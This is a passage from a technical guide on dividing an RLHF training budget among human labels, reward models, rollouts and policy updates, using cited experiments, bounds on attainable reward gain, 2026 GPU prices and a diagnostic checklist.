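Moving from old to fresh samples with the DPO loss raised the three scores by 5, 30 and 12 points. Replacing the DPO loss with GRPO's on fresh samples changed them by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9. Fresh samples therefore mattered much more than the choice of loss, at least for this model. Language models judged the two chat tests. Responses grew longer during chat training because the reward model scored longer responses higher, although the team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

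This fits with Swamy and colleagues' argument. Fresh samples contain no new information about people's preferences, but scoring them with the reward model gives the policy feedback on its current outputs. Asghari and colleagues found that online updates without a reward model were not competitive.

Another comparison shows how easily old samples can make a loss look bad. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained four models with one 8-billion-parameter reward model and about 7,500 prompts. PPO and GRPO sampled as they trained, while DPO used pairs sampled once from the initial model. These are the averages over three chat benchmarks, for models that answer without reasoning first:

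| Starting model, after fine-tuning on example answers | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

GRPO leads DPO by about 10 to 13 points, but Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that much of this gap comes from training DPO on old samples. Bhaskar and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for PPO and GRPO, which probably kept the DPO policies closer to where they started. PPO was not reliably better than DPO. When the team trained the raw Qwen model without first training it on example answers, DPO scored 0.9, PPO −22.0 and GRPO 23.5.

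### Choosing a method

Online DPO changes the loss but keeps most of the computation of reinforcement learning, because it still needs a reward model and several new responses per prompt. Training on only two of eight responses would save about 140 of the example's 2,300 GPU-hours, or 6%. Semi-online DPO saves compute more usefully because it suits asynchronous training, but it can be unstable. On chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable to use. They reduced sudden failures in DPO training by increasing a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are tiny.

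For a first project, offline DPO on comparisons of the policy's own responses is a sensible start because it takes only a few GPU-hours. The developer can then train a reward model on the same comparisons, use it to pick the best of 16 answers from the DPO policy, and ask people to compare each pick with a single answer from the same policy. Sampling for 400 prompts takes about 3 GPU-hours. If people clearly prefer the picked answers, the reward model can still improve the policy, and online training is worth trying with either the DPO loss or a policy-gradient loss. If they don't, better comparisons are likely to help more than policy gradients.

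## Dividing a budget between labels and optimisation

A developer who trains against a reward model can spend extra money on comparisons or on optimisation. For a simplified model of RLHF, Aouad and colleagues proved that the attainable gain in true reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and D, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and D is the KL budget. Increasing only the larger of these two quantities therefore brings no further gain.

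### Two limits on the gain

The model treats the possible responses as a long list. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The policy sees the labels and the prompt and picks a relevant response. Its average gain over the reference policy, Δ, satisfies

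Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The KL limit comes from a general inequality. The average of any quantity f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times (reward − μ), for some positive t. The reference policy picks without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its pick is normally distributed and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

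Δ ≤ D/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy therefore can't do better than someone who knows the exact rewards of those 2pM responses. That person would pick the best of them, or an unlabelled response if they are all below average. If Z is that person's gain, the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2), because the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t as before gives the label limit, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

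With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, a KL budget of 8 nats limits the gain to 4.0. Labels set a tighter limit, which is 2.0 with 3,000 comparisons and 3.6 with 300,000.

A policy can come close to these limits. With about 300,000 comparisons, people can compare every pair among 774 responses. This ranks all 774, so the policy can pick the highest-ranked relevant one. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels don't change how the gain grows, but averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

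### How the gain grew in the experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, and the gold model labelled 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

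They then used each reward model to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. One method was best-of-N. The other reweighted the sampled responses in proportion to e^(r/β), which approximates the best possible policy under a KL penalty. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of selection, and fitted a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains over ten values of M:

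| Reward model and labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, 34% of the labels differed from the exact ones. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It barely distinguishes √log M from log M, and for the smallest reward model the difference was not statistically significant.

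### What a hundred times as many labels buys

If 2pM is about equal to M, the leading term of the label limit is proportional to √(ln M). Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 25%:

| Comparisons | Label limit, relative to 3,000 | The same with p = 0.001 | Increase in the matching KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | |
| 30,000 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 2.3 nats |
| 300,000 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 4.6 nats |
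| 3,000,000 | 1.36 | 2.11 | 6.9 nats |

The third column shows how much the results depend on p, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Extra labels help more when few of the labelled responses are informative about a given prompt. A company with 300,000 comparisons of everyday chat may therefore gain little from adding more of them, but a lot from its first 3,000 comparisons of legal letters.

The last column sets D equal to the label limit, ln(2pM), so each tenfold increase in M adds about 2.3 nats, whatever p is. A developer should use this only to decide which way to move the KL limit. The right increase for a real run is probably larger, because policy-gradient training uses more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues found. After buying many more labels, it makes sense to loosen the old KL limit and find the new peak by comparing checkpoints.

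This evidence has several limits. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels. They increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment doesn't show what 300,000 comparisons spread over 300,000 prompts would achieve. The search also stopped at N = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, so it understates the gain wherever the gold reward was still rising at that point. The rewards were also not quite normally distributed. On four prompts that the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the bad side.

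The theory also assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose later pairs. A knockout tournament violates this assumption, since each round pairs the winners of the last one. With error-free labels, a tournament of 300,000 comparisons would find the best of 300,001 responses instead of the best of 774. The theorem therefore does not cover adaptive collection, so Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving in labels does not contradict it.

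### The share of compute that goes to updates

The optimisation budget also has to be divided between generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the policy. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) counted the operations used for each and asked which division gives the highest reward for a fixed total. They used GRPO to train adapters on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with mathematics problems and two responses per prompt. The runs were short, with 46 to 140 updates for the smallest model.

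The best run with the 3-billion-parameter policy and rule-based rewards spent about 72% of its operations on updates. The share was about 44% with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

These shares probably reflect the counting method more than any tuning. Wilhelm and Kao count an adapter update as roughly 85% of a full one. At the usual 2 and 6 operations per parameter per token, the 3-billion-parameter policy uses 6 billion operations per token to generate and 15.3 billion to update, so updates make up 72% of the total. The process reward model adds 14 billion operations per token, which reduces the update share to 43%. Almost any run with these models that trained once on every token it generated would have similar shares. Wilhelm and Kao themselves warn against concluding that a process reward model needs less learning.

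Their other results also give little reason to tune the share. They used small pilot runs to predict better settings, but runs at those settings did not beat the best reward already found. In cross-validation, assuming the same reward at every share predicted the results better than any fitted curve. The best accuracies under the five reward systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test problems, with a standard error of about 2 points.

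A stage's share of operations is also a poor guide to its share of running time. In the 8-billion-parameter example, updates account for half of the operations but only 6% of the running time if generation takes 90%.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

For a fixed number of rollouts, a developer can cover many prompts with few responses each or fewer prompts with many. Tang and colleagues derived a rule from their bound on how far a policy's measured objective can be from its true value. With n prompts and G responses to each, the sampling part of the bound is proportional to

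1/√n + 1/√(nG).

The total number of rollouts, nG, is fixed, so the second term can't change, and the first is smallest when n is as large as possible. The best choice is therefore G = 1, or one response per prompt. With 4,096 rollouts, one response to each of 4,096 prompts gives 0.031, and eight responses to each of 512 prompts give 0.060.

The rule changes if prompts are expensive to read. A model processes a prompt once and can reuse the result for every response to it. If processing the prompt costs c_prompt and writing one response costs c_response, the bound is smallest at

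G = (c_prompt / c_response)^(2/3),

or at 1 if this is less than 1. A prompt would have to cost about 23 times as much as a response to justify G = 8. That could happen with short answers about long documents, but not with messages to a landlord.

Tang and colleagues also give a version that replaces worst-case ranges with variances:

G ≈ √( (c_prompt / c_response) · (variance within prompts / variance between prompts) ).

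In the Pythia experiment, between 31% and 63% of the variance in the trained reward models' scores was within prompts. If prompts and responses cost the same, G is between 0.7 and 1.3, so one response per prompt is still about right.

This result applies to measuring a policy, not training one. For estimating an average score, a new prompt adds information that a second response to an old prompt can't. Estimating a gradient also requires a baseline, and with G = 1 there are no other responses to compute it from. RLOO would divide by zero, and every GRPO advantage would be zero. The formula of Gong, Ye and colleagues, which includes the noise from estimating the baseline, gave best group sizes between 4 and 24. One response per prompt is therefore better for comparing checkpoints, and a group is better for training unless the baseline comes from a critic or the other prompts in the batch.

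Training experiments suggest using larger groups. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the number of prompts per step, responses per prompt (the group size) and steps, with pass-or-fail rewards throughout. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, so the best group size rose with the total number of rollouts. On problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, the best size rose to 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On problems it almost never solved, the best size was smaller. With a training set of only 500 problems, the best size stopped rising at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

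Cheng and colleagues argue that large groups help because problems interfere with each other. An update that helps with one problem can make the policy worse at another, and with small groups the policy improved greatly on some problems while others ended with a pass rate close to zero. On the easier set, the validation reward varied by 9.2% across group sizes but by only 1.9% across numbers of prompts per step. On the harder set, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2% respectively.

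*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports no such effect. With 768 rollouts per step, groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 gave nearly the same curve. The two results are compatible, because the groups that helped Cheng and colleagues were far larger than these. Larger groups may also matter less for RLHF, because a reward model's graded scores distinguish better responses from worse ones even when a group contains no rare success.

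The number of responses can vary by prompt. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that predicts the policy's success rate on each prompt and assigns more responses where they reduce gradient noise most. With a learned reward, the spread of a prompt's past scores could guide the allocation instead, though this is untested.

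### Predicting the return on more compute

A developer can use the S-shaped curve from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* to estimate how much extending a run will improve performance. In the earlier example of that curve, each percentage point of performance took 400 GPU-hours as the run went from 2,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours, and 2,000 GPU-hours as it went from 6,000 to 18,000.

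The study's recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods that the team chose by comparing fitted curves instead of early scores. Early scores can be misleading because some choices that look better at first have a lower ceiling. Small batches did better early on but later fell behind. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic set-up. It made little difference whether the trainer divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's or not at all. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

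Later work found limits to such forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in mathematics they were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but that they varied more in coding and planning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that a short run can't reveal the ceiling, because the curve flattens only late in training. They instead fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which means each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. This line fits the early part of a run but doesn't predict the plateau.

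ScaleRL's curve is affordable because its rewards are automatic checks of mathematics answers. Every 100 steps, the team checked 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems. Replacing those 16,000 checks with human comparisons at $1.30 each would cost about $20,800 per point on the curve.

### Pricing a run against 20,000 labels

The price of a GPU-hour has risen well above the $1.75 used in the earlier estimates. Completed rentals of Nvidia H100s averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour on one index in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The 2,300-hour run with 8-billion-parameter models costs about $6,300 at the transaction price and $8,100 at the advertised one.

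Newer chips don't automatically reduce the bill. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 per GPU-hour for the B200 in late November. At that price, a B200 would have to finish the work about 3.5 times as fast as an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour to cost the same.

At the prices collected earlier, 20,000 labels cost about $200 from a model, $13,400 from people comparing short summaries, $26,000 from people comparing chatbot replies and $320,000 from lawyers judging legal work. Human labels would have to cost 32 cents each to match the cost of the run. Human labels for chatbot replies cost about four times as much as the run, before any minimum contract.

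Larger models change the balance. If GPU-hours grow in proportion to the size of the models, and the labels stay the same, the costs at $2.74 per GPU-hour and $1.30 per label are:

| Size of policy and reward model | GPU-hours | Cost of the run | Cost of the labels | Labels' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 290 | $800 | $26,000 | 97% |
| 8 billion | 2,300 | $6,300 | $26,000 | 80% |
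| 33 billion | 9,500 | $26,000 | $26,000 | 50% |
| 70 billion | 20,100 | $55,000 | $26,000 | 32% |
| 400 billion | 115,000 | $315,000 | $26,000 | 8% |

Repeated runs, like larger models, increase optimisation's share of the budget, because the labels can be reused. Four runs with the 8-billion-parameter model cost about as much as the labels.

A small project, such as one training 1-billion-parameter models, should therefore avoid wasting labels. It is reasonable to generate many candidate responses and ask people to compare only the most informative pairs. With 400-billion-parameter models, avoiding failed runs matters more, and an extra $26,000 on labels is a small price for preventing one.

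The choice of what to buy next depends on the gain per dollar, not the share of the total. By the leading term of the label limit, doubling the labels from 20,000 to 40,000 would raise the attainable gain by about 3.4% for $26,000. Spending $6,300 would buy about 4,850 labels and raise the attainable gain by 1.1%. The same money would pay for a second run of the same length. If the KL budget is the tighter limit on the gain, doubling the KL budget could raise that limit by up to 41%. If labels are the tighter limit, extra optimisation would add nothing or make the policy worse.

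A larger reward model can cost less than more labels or more optimisation. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one would raise scoring time from 46 GPU-hours to about 400 and add roughly $1,000, the price of 750 human comparisons. Training the larger model on the existing 20,000 comparisons would take about another 12 GPU-hours at full speed, though it would need more than a terabyte of GPU memory. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave a higher and later peak, but they tested only up to 3 billion parameters, so the larger model should first be checked for better accuracy on the policy's own responses.

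The size of the policy is harder to choose from these figures, because a larger policy starts out better. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. This suggests that a developer with a small budget should prioritise a better starting model over a longer run. A stronger open model is free to download, but if it is also larger, each training step costs more.

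### Choosing the next purchase from the symptoms

If a run has stopped improving, or money is left over after it, a developer can use four checks to decide what to buy. The cheap ones come first because they may make the others unnecessary.

1. **Compare the learned reward of the last two checkpoints.** The trainer already has these scores.
2. **Ask people to compare responses from the same two checkpoints.** At $1.30 each, 400 comparisons cost $520. If people still prefer the newer checkpoint, the only thing to buy is more training steps.
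3. **If the learned reward rose but people saw no improvement, test the reward model.** Use the 400 new judgements to repeat the comparison between reward models trained on half and on all of the labels, and add a larger model trained on all of them. If two models disagree on 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.9 points, so only a gap of about 4 points is clear.
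4. **If the learned reward did not rise either, test the gradient.** First check that the scores within each prompt are spread out. Then split the prompts in one batch into two halves, calculate the gradient of the reward from each half without the KL penalty, and measure the cosine of the angle between the two.

The last measurement shows whether more rollouts would help. If the cosine between the halves is 0.1, most of each gradient is noise. By Wei and colleagues' formula, the whole batch then has an expected cosine of 0.43 with the true gradient, and doubling the batch would raise it to 0.55. If the cosine between the halves is 0.8, doubling the batch would raise the expected cosine only from 0.94 to 0.97. When the halves agree but the reward stays flat, the KL penalty may be cancelling the gradient from the reward, and lowering β would not add to the budget.

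| Learned reward | Human judgement | Further evidence | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Improving | | More training steps |
| Rising | Flat or worse | All the labels give a more accurate reward model than half | Labels, on the latest policy's responses |
| Rising | Flat or worse | The larger reward model is more accurate | The larger reward model |
| Flat | Flat | Scores within each prompt are almost equal | A reward model that separates the responses, or different prompts |
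| Flat | Flat | Scores are spread out, but the half-batch gradients disagree | More rollouts per step |
| Flat | Flat | The half-batch gradients agree | Nothing yet; lower β and continue |
| Either | Flat | The reward model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other | Nothing |

More than one row can apply. If more labels and a larger reward model would both improve accuracy, the larger model usually costs less when the policy is small. A developer who buys more rollouts should also raise the learning rate. Cheng and colleagues found that increasing it with the square root of the number of rollouts per step worked better than keeping it constant or raising it in proportion.

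The last row requires a second person to judge some of the same pairs. If two people agree on 70% of them and the reward model agrees with each person about 70% of the time, more labels of the same kind probably won't improve the policy much. The developer can keep the best checkpoint and save the rest of the budget for a task where people can still tell good responses from bad ones.
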